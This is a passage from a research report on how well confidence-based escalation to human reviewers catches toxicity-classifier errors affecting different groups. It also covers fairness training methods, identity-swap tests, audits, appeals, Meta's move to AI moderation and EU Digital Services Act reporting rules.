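On this reading, both studies of Civil Comments mainly found abuse that escapes review, rather than harmless comments that the model removes with high confidence. Such removals are more likely when a model's scores are too high, as they were in Yadav's audit.

### Why rescaling and separate thresholds did not help

Temperature scaling, which corrects all scores by the same rule, did not help any of the three models that Surana trained. The best setting on the validation data left the scores unchanged. The ordinary model was already well calibrated on comments that mention no group, which are the majority, so a correction large enough to help the other comments would have left the majority worse calibrated.

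A platform could instead set a separate threshold for each group. Borkan and colleagues' measures help to show when this can work. Suppose comments about one group score around 0.6 when harmless and 0.9 when toxic, while other comments score around 0.1 when harmless and 0.6 when toxic. A single threshold of 0.5 would flag every comment about the group. Raising the group's threshold to 0.75 would fix this, and the platform could raise the group's review band as well. But if harmless and toxic comments about the group both score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, no threshold can separate them.

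Surana's model was closer to the second situation for some groups. A toxic comment that mentioned white people scored higher than a harmless one only 76% of the time, compared with 93% for comments about Christians. Separate thresholds reduced the excess error for comments about white people by 0.2 points, but raised it by 1.9 points for comments about Muslims and 1.1 points for those about women. Surana chose the thresholds on a validation set of 20,000 comments, so the ones for small groups depended on very little data. A larger sample might prevent the increases, but it wouldn't make the scores better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones.

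### Whether fairer training preserves useful confidence

If thresholds can't fix the scores, the alternative is to change how the model learns them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{g}\;\big(\text{average loss on group } g\big)$$

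It needs group labels only during training. Jones and colleagues found that it made accuracy much more similar across groups on their five datasets. Escalation then generally helped the worst group about as much as the group-agnostic reference would, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray tasks.

Surana found that group DRO removed the clear differences in calibration between groups, but only because it made the model badly calibrated on everything, with a calibration error of 0.118 even on comments that mention no group. As the model escalated more comments, its error rate on the ones it still decided rose, so escalating by uncertainty was worse than escalating at random.

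The two studies differ in ways that explain much of this conflict:

| | Jones and colleagues | Surana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model for toxicity | BERT | DistilBERT, which is smaller |
| Training comments | 269,038 | 160,000 |
| Groups | Four, based on toxicity and mention of Christianity | Many, based on toxicity and the first identity mentioned |
| Other datasets tested with Group DRO | Four | None |

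Surana's version of Group DRO didn't achieve its first aim. The excess error for comments about white people was 20.5 points, compared with 19.9 under ordinary training. Jones and colleagues argue that escalation becomes fairer once the model is about equally accurate for each group, and Surana's model didn't meet that condition. One reason may be that comments mentioning no identity still had 83% of the total weight in training, so the method had shifted little weight to the groups it was meant to help.

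The positive result therefore has better support, at least when there are a few groups with thousands of examples each. Surana's result is still a warning that fairness training can leave a model with confidence scores that no longer work for escalation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that Group DRO changes confidence scores. On an artificial dataset, it raised accuracy on a minority group from almost zero to about half but lowered the scores, so a platform would have to reset any fixed thresholds.

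A simpler method, reweighting, gives training examples from small groups more weight. In Surana's test, it made the model better at ranking harmless comments about white people below ordinary toxic comments. But it also raised the share of those harmless comments scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%, and Group DRO raised it to 9.3%. One comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" went from 0.88 to 0.99 under both methods. Both were meant to reduce bias, but they produced more of the high-scoring false positives that escalation by uncertainty misses.

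Kuzmin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reweighting, which gave the best balance between fairness and error detection of the seven methods they tested. On biographies, it made the model fairer without making its uncertainty less useful. Another method reduced accuracy on the same data by only 1.5% but made a combined measure of error at all levels of coverage 34% worse, so a platform that checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

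Their results also depended on the mix of groups in the test data. When it matched the biased training set, most of the methods made escalation less effective. When the researchers balanced the groups, most of the loss in effectiveness disappeared on biographies, and the methods they recommend improved both accuracy and escalation on the tweets. A platform would have to repeat the test on its own traffic, with enough comments about each group to count the confident errors.

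A later paper from the same line of research, *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2025), uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to estimate bias and choose which predictions to correct. This method identified problematic predictions better than standard uncertainty measures did.

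## Other ways to find and correct unequal errors

To find the errors that escalation by uncertainty misses, a platform needs a signal that doesn't depend on the model's doubt about each comment. It can change the group named in a comment and score it again, review some confident decisions at random, or learn from users' appeals. Some researchers also propose using uncertainty to measure how fairly a model treats different groups.

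### Measuring unfairness with uncertainty

*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of 11 hate speech models with the judgements of different groups of raters. Eight of the models were classifiers and three were general language models, including Mistral-7B. The messages came from SBIC (44,671 messages, with about three ratings each) and CREHate (1,580 messages, with about 27 ratings each). Both collections record the raters' gender and ethnicity, so the researchers could see which groups' judgements the outputs matched. They did not test how the models classify comments about each group.

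They first calculated F1, a common measure that combines the share of flagged messages that are hateful with the share of hateful messages that the model flags. By F1, the models predicted women's labels better in 15 of 22 comparisons.

Their second measure uses the model's probabilities. With two possible labels, it starts from this figure for each rating:

$$\delta=(1-p_{\text{rater}})^2-(1-p_{\text{majority}})^2$$

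The two *p*'s are the probabilities that the model gives to the rater's label and to the majority's label. Suppose one rater calls a message hateful, most others disagree, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.2. Then δ is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. If the rater agrees with the majority, δ is zero. For each group of raters, Urbinati and colleagues counted how often δ was negative, zero or positive, and used KL divergence to measure how far these shares were from the shares for all raters. (They present this as conformal prediction, but it involves no prediction sets and no guarantee.)

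On SBIC, the divergence was lowest for white men with nine of the 11 models and usually higher for non-white raters. Urbinati and colleagues infer that the models have a bias against non-white people that F1 does not reveal. They expect the models to diverge further from non-white people's judgements as language changes.

The evidence for this is weak. On CREHate, non-white men had the lowest divergence with 10 of the 11 models. The eleventh model's figures are identical to another model's figures on SBIC, which looks like a copying error. Urbinati and colleagues also report that uncertainty and F1 are uncorrelated, but they used a t-test, which compares averages and can't measure correlation.

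A more basic problem is that the divergence hardly reflects the model's confidence. About 95% of the ratings in SBIC and 90% in CREHate match the majority, so δ is zero for them however sure the model is. For the rest, only the sign of δ counts, so a model that is 51% sure gets the same result as one that is 99% sure. A group's divergence therefore depends heavily on how often its members disagree with the majority, regardless of the model. This would explain why the divergence for non-white women on CREHate was almost the same, between 0.0015 and 0.0018, for ten very different models.

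A second test in the same study takes the size of δ into account. Urbinati and colleagues sorted raters into four clusters by their pattern of δ values and checked whether the clusters differed in gender and ethnicity. The differences were small for Mistral-7B, which they consider the best compromise between performance and uncertainty. The differences were largest for MuRIL, which had the lowest uncertainty overall, so low uncertainty does not show that a model fits every group equally well.

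### Doubt about right answers and confidence in wrong ones

A group's average uncertainty combines situations that have very different consequences under escalation:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | A reviewer checks a decision that needed no change | A reviewer can correct the error |
| High confidence | The right decision stands | The error stands |

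A group with many uncertain but correct decisions has a higher average uncertainty than a group with many confident errors, even though the second group is worse off.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. They score each answer from −1 (confidently wrong) through 0 (undecided) to 1 (confidently right). They then compare the scores for two sentences that differ only in a pronoun:

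$$\text{fairness}=1-\tfrac12\,|D_A-D_B|$$

where *D* is the score for each version. In their test, a language model has to say which of two occupations a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" thoroughness, and Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83%. When the pronoun was "his", it gave "nurse" 38.6% and "physician" 37.1%. Both answers were right, so a measure based on errors would find no bias. The scores were about 0.90 and 0, however, which makes the fairness 0.55.

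Mistral-7B ranked fourth of ten models on the gap in error rates between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences, but last on the new measure, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Urbinati and colleagues had rated the same model highly. Both results may be right because the studies used different tasks, but a platform shouldn't assume that a model's fairness ranking on one task applies to moderation.

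Even this measure doesn't show which errors reviewers would miss. A model with scores of 0.9 for one group and 0.4 for another makes no mistakes and has a fairness of 0.75. A model with scores of −0.4 and −0.9 has the same fairness, but it is wrong about both groups and probably too confident about the second for those errors to be sent to reviewers. A model that is confidently wrong about everyone has a fairness of 1, the maximum.

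*Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) shows with artificial data that a model can be equally accurate for two groups without being equally uncertain about them, and vice versa. In one example, a model was 95% accurate for both groups, but its average uncertainty was 0.49 for one and 0.11 for the other. In another, uncertainty was almost equal (0.34 and 0.32), but accuracy was 74% for one group and 93% for the other. To find out whether confident errors affect one group more, a platform has to count them in comments with trusted labels.

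### Changing the group named in a comment

An identity-swap test changes only the group named in a comment and compares the scores, so it needs no labels. If a comment scores 0.95 when it mentions gay people and 0.30 when it mentions straight people, at least one score is probably wrong, even though 0.95 is a confident score.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, built a system called FairToT that runs this test while a language model is moderating. One of its templates is a sentence stating that a group "should not be allowed to live here". FairToT calculates two indicators, where lower is better:

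- Sentence Fairness Variance is the variance of the scores when different groups appear in the same sentence, averaged over all sentences.
- Entity Fairness Dispersion starts with one group and measures how much the effect of naming it varies from sentence to sentence. It then averages this over all groups.

To decide whether to score a sentence again, FairToT combines the variance for that sentence, *V*, with the average variance for the groups, *E*:

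$$R=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{V}{0.25}+\tfrac12\,E$$

If *R* is at least 0.35, the model receives a new prompt with instructions to check that the versions differ only in the group named, judge the harm without considering the group, and give every version nearly the same score.

The trigger misses gaps that could change a moderation decision. In the researchers' example, a sentence scores 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.69 when it is about white people and 0.82 when it is about immigrants. With a removal threshold of 0.8, two versions would come down and one would stay up. But the variance of the scores is only 0.006, and with a typical *E* of 0.14, *R* is about 0.08. For *R* to reach 0.35, the scores would have to vary as much as if half the groups got 0.10 and the other half 0.85.

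Ren and colleagues tested FairToT with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models, on three collections. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on veiled hate speech from US extremist accounts are typical:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence Fairness Variance | 0.112 to 0.120 | 0.00007 to 0.00011 |
| Entity Fairness Dispersion | 0.142 to 0.165 | 0.015 to 0.035 |

The prompt itself produces the first improvement. It tells the model to keep all scores within 0.02 of one another and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to them in turn. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, almost exactly the figure that Ren and colleagues report after correction. The result therefore shows that the model followed the instruction, not that it judged the sentences more fairly.

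The second improvement is less consistent. In the main test on another collection, ToxiGen, Entity Fairness Dispersion fell to between 0.014 and 0.038 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a separate test of FairToT's components, it was 0.187 for the full system on ToxiGen, about as high as without correction.

Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would do perfectly on both indicators but be useless for moderation. It may be safer to use the test to send comments with large gaps to a reviewer than to make the model's scores equal. The test of mixed-language messages described earlier supports this, since comparing two versions of a message caught most of the hateful ones that the confidence rule had let through.

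The cost need not be high. Fewer than one in ten of the Civil Comments in Surana's test set named a group. If the same were true of Facebook's 60 billion monthly posts, using Yadav's cheap model to score ten swapped versions of each post that named a group would cost about $1.3 million a month, slightly less than scoring every post once.

Swapping in another group may make a sentence about the history of slavery false or absurd, and then the scores should differ. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes 100,000 candidate pairs of comments based on Civil Comments, of which 42,500 came from replacing words, 42,500 from a model that rewrites text in another style, and 15,000 from GPT-3. Rewriting can produce more natural pairs than replacing words, but it can also change the tone, so someone still has to check that both versions deserve the same score.

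A model can also pass the test and still be unfair. If it wrongly flags every comment that names any minority, swapping one minority for another won't change its decision. And the test can't detect when a model misreads dialect.

### Reviewing confident decisions at random

A random audit can find any kind of error that reviewers are able to recognise. The platform sends reviewers a random sample of the comments that the model decided by itself. The necessary sample depends on the error rate *p* and the acceptable margin of error *m*:

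$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the true error rate for comments about a group is 5%, and the group appears in 1% of traffic. At 30 seconds per comment, an audit would require:

| Margin of error | Comments about the group | Reviewer time | Comments if the platform samples all traffic | Reviewer time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±2 points | 457 | 4 hours | 45,700 | 380 hours |
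| ±1 point | 1,825 | 15 hours | 182,500 | 1,520 hours |

A platform should therefore find comments about the group first and sample from those. A word list or a second classifier can find them cheaply, but it will miss coded references and comments linked to the group only by the writer's dialect. A small sample of all comments can help estimate how many it misses.

Comparing groups takes similar effort. If the error rates for two groups are 5% and 10%, a sample of about 430 comments from each group has an 80% chance of revealing the difference.

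Estimating how much abuse the model misses is harder, because only toxic comments count towards that rate. If 10% of the comments about a group are toxic, a platform needs ten times as many comments to estimate the share of toxic ones the model misses. Estimating a miss rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,600 comments about the group, or 460,000 from all traffic.

Reviewers' own errors can distort an audit more than a small sample does. As in the earlier example, if the model is wrong on 5% of comments and reviewers misjudge 10%, they will disagree with the model on 14%, and the platform will estimate the model's error rate at nearly three times its true value. A majority vote among three independent reviewers lowers the estimate to about 7.5%. But reviewers who misread a group's dialect will also tend to agree with a model that misreads it, so voting won't help unless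 some of them know the dialect.

### Learning from appeals

Users who appeal removals find some errors for free. They choose the cases themselves, so appeals can reveal mistakes that nobody at the platform thought to look for, such as a new slang term that the model misclassifies as a slur.

However, appeals are a poor way to compare errors between groups. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and one group appeals 20% of the removals while the other appeals only 5%. The platform receives 200 valid appeals from the first group and 50 from the second, although it wrongly removed the same number of comments from each. A legal right to appeal doesn't remove the difference if some people don't know the procedure, can't use it in their own language, or expect to lose.

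The share of appeals that succeed doesn't reliably show which group is affected by more errors, since people may appeal only when they have a strong case. A platform could instead review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. It might find, for example, that 3% of these removals were wrong for posts about one group and 12% for posts about another, a difference that appeals data could miss.

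Appeals also come mostly from people whose comments the platform removed. When the platform leaves abuse up, the person harmed is usually someone other than the commenter. That person may be able to report the comment, but reporting depends on the same knowledge and trust as appealing.

### Building fairness into the escalation rule

Audits and appeals find errors after the model makes its decisions. Other methods change how the model selects comments to escalate, so that it misses fewer errors about particular groups. One standard, equalized coverage, requires a model's prediction sets to contain the right label equally often for each group. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, however, it made the benefit to human decision-makers less equal across groups.

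Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, address the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, in which escalation helps some groups less than others. Their standard, sufficiency, requires that once we know what the model has extracted from a comment, knowing the group adds no information about whether the comment is toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\Phi,\text{group }a)=P(\text{toxic}\mid\Phi,\text{group }b)$$

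Here Φ is the model's internal representation of the comment. If the condition holds, the platform can calibrate the scores for all groups at once. In every group, low-confidence decisions are then wrong more often than high-confidence ones. Lee and colleagues prove that escalating the least confident decisions can't lower any group's accuracy or precision (the share of flags that are right) on the remaining decisions.

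One method is to train a small predictor for each group on a shared representation of the comments, and to penalise the representation if a comment's own group predictor does better than one chosen at random. If the predictors become interchangeable, knowing the group no longer improves the prediction. The method requires group labels for the training comments.

They tested it on Civil Comments, comparing comments that mention Christianity with those that don't. Both columns are averages over all levels of coverage.

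| Training method | Accuracy | Gap in precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 2.6 points |
| Group DRO | 94.4% | 1.3 points |
| Sufficiency | 94.3% | 1.0 point |

Sufficiency reduced the gap by more than half but was only 0.3 points better than Group DRO, the method described earlier that focuses on the group with the highest loss. The ordinary model was also a weak comparison, since labeling every comment in the full collection harmless would be about 92% accurate. On income data, where the researchers had removed most of one group's high-earning examples, sufficiency cut the average gap from 22 points to 2 but lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 88.7%.

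Jones and colleagues found the worst results on toxic comments that mention Christianity, which the guarantee does not cover. Sufficiency applies to all comments that mention Christianity, toxic and harmless together, so a model can satisfy it and still confidently miss many of the toxic ones. The guarantee also depends on calibration within each group, which Surana's model did not achieve.

The results may also not be reproducible. Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate them and reported the attempt in *[¬Re] Reproducing 'Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency'*, published in ReScience C, which uses "¬Re" to mark unsuccessful replications.

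Calibrated scores do not guarantee fair decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that a single threshold typically can't meet the standard fairness criteria. Suppose a platform removes every comment scored above 0.7. If the removed comments about one group mostly score 0.95 and those about another mostly score 0.75, then about 5% of removals are wrong for the first group and about 25% for the second, even with perfect calibration. The paper works out the best decision rules that avoid this, some of which are partly random.

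Two other methods set limits for each group directly. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets the designer impose a fairness constraint and choose how often the model may decline to decide for each group, on the idea that a classifier can be both fair and accurate if it leaves enough cases undecided. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) controls the error rate among flagged cases separately for each group. Its example uses criminal records and a limit of 25%. In moderation, either method would require the platform to know which group a comment concerns, and would move part of the problem to the reviewers.

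Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, also considered which reviewers get each case. They trained a classifier together with a system that chooses among reviewers, and minimised the loss for whichever group was doing worst. They tested it on about 25,000 tweets with 20 simulated reviewers, of whom 15 were less accurate on tweets in African-American English and five on other tweets.

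| | All tweets | African-American English | Other tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Five reviewers chosen at random | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Joint training | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Joint training for the worst-off group | 98% | 97% | 98% |

This is the best result of any fair method here on abusive language, but it needs far more staff than a platform has. The system gave about 95% of its weight to reviewers, so even the version limited to five votes would use almost five human judgements for every tweet. The labels may also be biased, and the classifier could be so accurate on African-American English partly because it learned to call such tweets offensive as readily as the original raters did.

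A platform would also have to find out which reviewers are good at which dialects. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) simulated 40 reviewers, only ten of them experienced mainly with African-American English. When the system started with two suitable reviewers identified for each dialect, it was 88% accurate on tweets in African-American English but 72% accurate on other tweets.

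### Whether more review is a benefit or a burden

All these methods can give one group more human attention than another. Choosing cases by uncertainty alone already does this, because a model can be less certain about one group than another. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), a model trained on income data was much less certain about high-earning women, who were rare in the data, than about any other group.

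One view is that more human review protects a group whose comments the model often misjudges. If a model handles a group's language poorly, its automatic decisions on that group's comments most need checking. On this view, requiring equal review rates would move reviewers from comments where they correct many mistakes to comments where they correct few.

The opposing view is that extra review burdens commenters even when reviewers are accurate. If a platform hides uncertain comments until someone reads them, harmless posts about a particular religion may appear hours late, after the conversation has moved on.

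Review can also lead to stricter enforcement for comments about one group than for comments about another. Suppose 2% of comments about each group break a minor rule that the model can't detect, and reviewers read 30% of the comments about the first group and 8% of those about the second. They will remove 0.6% of the comments about the first group for breaking the rule and 0.16% of those about the second. Every removal is correct under the policy, but people who discuss the first group are almost four times as likely to lose a comment for the same behaviour.

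The argument that human review protects a group is stronger when reviewers understand the group's language, decide quickly enough that comments don't stay hidden for long, and correct the model's mistakes without often overturning its correct decisions. A platform can reduce the burden of review by leaving uncertain comments visible in the meantime, unless the likely harm is serious, and by asking reviewers to settle only the question that caused the escalation. To find out whether review mainly protects or burdens people in its own system, the platform would have to record, for each group, how many errors reviewers correct, how many they add, and how long harmless comments stay hidden.

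## How platforms use human review and what the law requires

Outsiders can't count confident errors on a real platform the way researchers can in public datasets. No major platform is known to publish the scores at which it sends comments to reviewers, or its error rate at different levels of confidence. Companies do describe in general terms which work they automate and which they leave to people, and EU law requires them to disclose some figures. Much of the public record concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which spent 2026 moving review work from people to language models.

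### What sends a post to a reviewer

Meta came closest to describing escalation by uncertainty in *How We Review Content* (2020), where it wrote that its systems may remove a post when they are near-certain that it breaks the rules, and that they pass less certain cases to reviewers. On a page last updated in November 2024, Meta similarly says that most posts clearly break the rules or clearly don't, and that people review the harder ones, such as posts with an unclear sentiment, complex language or an image that depends on context.

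Meta queues posts for review when its model is uncertain about them, but then ranks them by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. If two posts are equally harmful and spreading equally fast, the last factor puts one that scores 0.8 ahead of one that scores 0.5, although the model is less sure about the post that scores 0.5. Meta does not disclose how it weights the three factors.

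| Signal | How Meta describes its effect |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | People review posts that software can't classify clearly |
| Severity | Posts that could cause serious harm, especially offline, get priority |
| Reach | Posts that are spreading quickly get priority |
| Likelihood of a violation | Posts that are more likely to break the rules get priority |
| User report | A person or software handles it |
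| Appeal | People make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account |

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on reported posts, many of them harmless or only mildly objectionable. Software now settles a report by itself whenever it can analyse the post, so a user's report doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post. This saves time, but if a model has confidently scored a veiled threat as harmless, a report about the threat could go back to software that makes the same mistake.

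Some smaller communities use a simpler rule. A plugin for the forum software Discourse flags posts for moderators when their toxicity scores pass a threshold. Administrators can see and change the threshold, which is fairly high by default. Because the plugin escalates posts by toxicity score rather than by uncertainty, a comment near 0.5 may get no attention.

### The end of Perspective

The Discourse plugin gets its scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier used in several of the studies above. Google will switch Perspective off after 31 December 2026, according to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and won't help users move to a replacement. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

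A forum that switches models will need to label some of its own comments and set a new threshold, because the two models' scores may be calibrated differently.

After December, researchers will no longer be able to score new comments with Perspective API, a common tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that involve the tool, of which 18 are critiques. Of the other 223 papers, 83 used it as a baseline for new classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

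### Meta moves review to language models

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years". It promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools use large language models and that Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied reviewers.

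Meta keeps some decisions for people, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It chose these for their consequences rather than for model uncertainty. It also keeps the "most complex" decisions for people, which could include uncertain ones, but it doesn't explain how its systems identify complex decisions.

In the spring, Meta also eliminated about 8,000 jobs, 10% of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the cuts affected the teams that handle hate speech and harassment. It warns that the consequences will be worst in countries where Meta's past failures helped online abuse turn into violence.

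By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review at Meta, according to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that people still usually handle appeals.

Reports differ on how much review Meta plans to hand to AI next. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes a plan for AI to handle 90% of all review tasks by the end of 2026. But iFeng and *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) both apply a figure of more than 90% only to certain types of content. The narrower version is probably right, because a writer summarizing the plan is more likely to drop a qualification than two outlets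 are to invent the same one.

The 50% is a share of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, not of all posts. In effect, Meta has replaced the reviewer with a second model. This can work well if the second model can reliably classify posts that the first cannot, but it achieves much less if both make the same mistakes, as two language models seemed to do in the GitHub study described earlier.

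In November, The Guardian published accounts from Meta employees. As Harrison Dupré summarises them, some moderation teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee found whole teams gone. Employees reported that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They said users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

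These accounts come from a few employees and include no error rates. People who handle complaints also see the failures but not the millions of correct decisions. Still, Meta doesn't answer the criticism by saying that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, because a model can process a language and still be bad at judging content in it.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" can show

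Meta replied that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average, the figure mentioned earlier, and found 10% more violations in the same tests. Its statement doesn't include the error rates behind the comparison, the size of the test, or the languages and rules it covered. A 13% reduction could mean an AI error rate of 8.7% if the human rate was 10%, or about 26% if the human rate was 30%.

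An average can also hide the problem that the employees described. Suppose 80% of the posts in a test are in English and people misjudge 10% of posts in every language. If the AI misjudges 8% of the English posts and 11.5% of the others, it makes 13% fewer mistakes than people do overall but 15% more on the non-English posts.

The average also leaves open who does better on the posts that are hard for the AI. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but people do much better where it is uncertain:

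| | Share of posts | Errors by AI | Errors by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is confident | 90% | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| AI is uncertain | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| All posts | 100% | 8.7% | 10% |

If the AI decided the first group and people decided the second, the combined error rate would be 6.7%, lower than if either decided both groups. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's systems follow this pattern unless Meta publishes its test results by level of confidence.

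Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that, before deploying a system, the company compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If Meta calculated the 13% in the same way, a "mistake" is a disagreement with an expert. That standard is sensible for explicit threats, but if the experts misread a reclaimed slur, an AI that misread it the same way would be counted as correct.

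In early tests described in the March announcement, the AI caught twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and it stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. Neither result is much evidence of how well the AI judges insults or sarcasm, where people often disagree about the right answer.

### The error rates that Meta publishes

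Meta also publishes what it calls enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one in eleven Facebook removals was a mistake. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which introduced the measure, implied that about one in ten removals was a mistake.

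Meta sometimes uses a lower figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because Meta removes only a small share of posts. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and at 200 billion, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals.

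Precision covers only false positives. For violations that stay up, Meta reports prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with the improvement. This is some of the best public evidence that these models can help, although it again concerns content that is easier to define than toxicity.

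Measured prevalence depends on how a sample of posts is labelled. In late 2025, the figure for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, which Meta attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta has also begun to use AI for these measurements. If the model used for measurement misses the same abuse as the model used for enforcement, the statistics will leave that abuse out.

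For hate speech, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists how common violations are, how many posts Meta acted on, how many of those it found before anyone reported them, and how many decisions users appealed or Meta reversed. These measures can't show whether the remaining errors were made with high confidence or mainly affected comments about particular groups.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

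The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to regulate online platforms. It doesn't require escalation by uncertainty, and it generally lets a platform remove a comment without any human involvement. It requires human involvement later, if somebody complains:

1. The platform removes a comment and gives its author a statement of reasons, which must disclose any use of automation in the decision.
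2. The author has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a comment can also complain if the platform decided to leave it up.
3. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".
4. If the user is still dissatisfied, they can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

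Complaints can therefore alert qualified staff to errors the classifier made with high confidence, which escalation by uncertainty misses. But this protection depends on somebody complaining, and some groups may complain less often than others.

Article 20(6) also doesn't specify how much work the staff must do. It sets no minimum time per complaint and doesn't forbid showing staff the model's answer. A reviewer who approves hundreds of automated recommendations an hour might satisfy a loose reading of the rule while correcting few mistakes.

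The duty is broader than Meta's public promise about disabled accounts, because it also covers the removal of a single comment. But it applies to services in the EU, so users in Kenya or India can't rely on it, and very small companies are generally exempt.

The independent bodies also have limited power. Experts at Appeals Centre Europe check whether a platform followed its own policies, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favor by default. Its decisions are not binding, and it is still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they have carried them out.

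### The duty to report errors

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, in which they must explain what they use automation for, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and describe any safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The European Commission notes that these platforms must also describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills.

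This breakdown could reveal some of the problems Meta's employees described, for example if a model makes twice as many mistakes in Hungarian as in German. It won't help with Tamil or Swahili, which are not official EU languages. The law also doesn't require error rates by the model's confidence or by the group a comment mentions. A platform whose model is usually uncertain when it makes a mistake can therefore report the same error rate as one whose model is usually confident, although reviewers could fix far more of the first platform's mistakes.

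A reported error rate also depends on how the platform looks for errors. Suppose it makes 100,000 automated removals, of which 9,000 are wrong, and users successfully appeal 900 of those. Auditing a random sample of removals would give an error rate of about 9%, while counting only successful appeals would give 0.9%.

Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) used to differ too much to compare easily. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates, which cover the accuracy of automated systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils new transparency rules under DSA for intermediary service providers*. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover July to December 2025 and, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026),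 were due in late February 2026.

### What the first standard reports contain

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the transparency reports from eight platforms against a public EU database, where platforms must record each moderation decision that affects a user. The eight are Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Together they sent 630 million records for the six months, or about 40 every second.

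All eight had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of their data. Some used different procedures for the report and the database, so their own figures contradicted each other. The law requires platforms to submit records without undue delay, but the wait varied widely:

| Platform | Typical delay before a record reached the database | Interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | Less than a day | – |
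| YouTube | 1 day | – |
| TikTok | 17.6 days | No records on 36 days |
| X | 30.9 days | Almost no records in the first 56 days |

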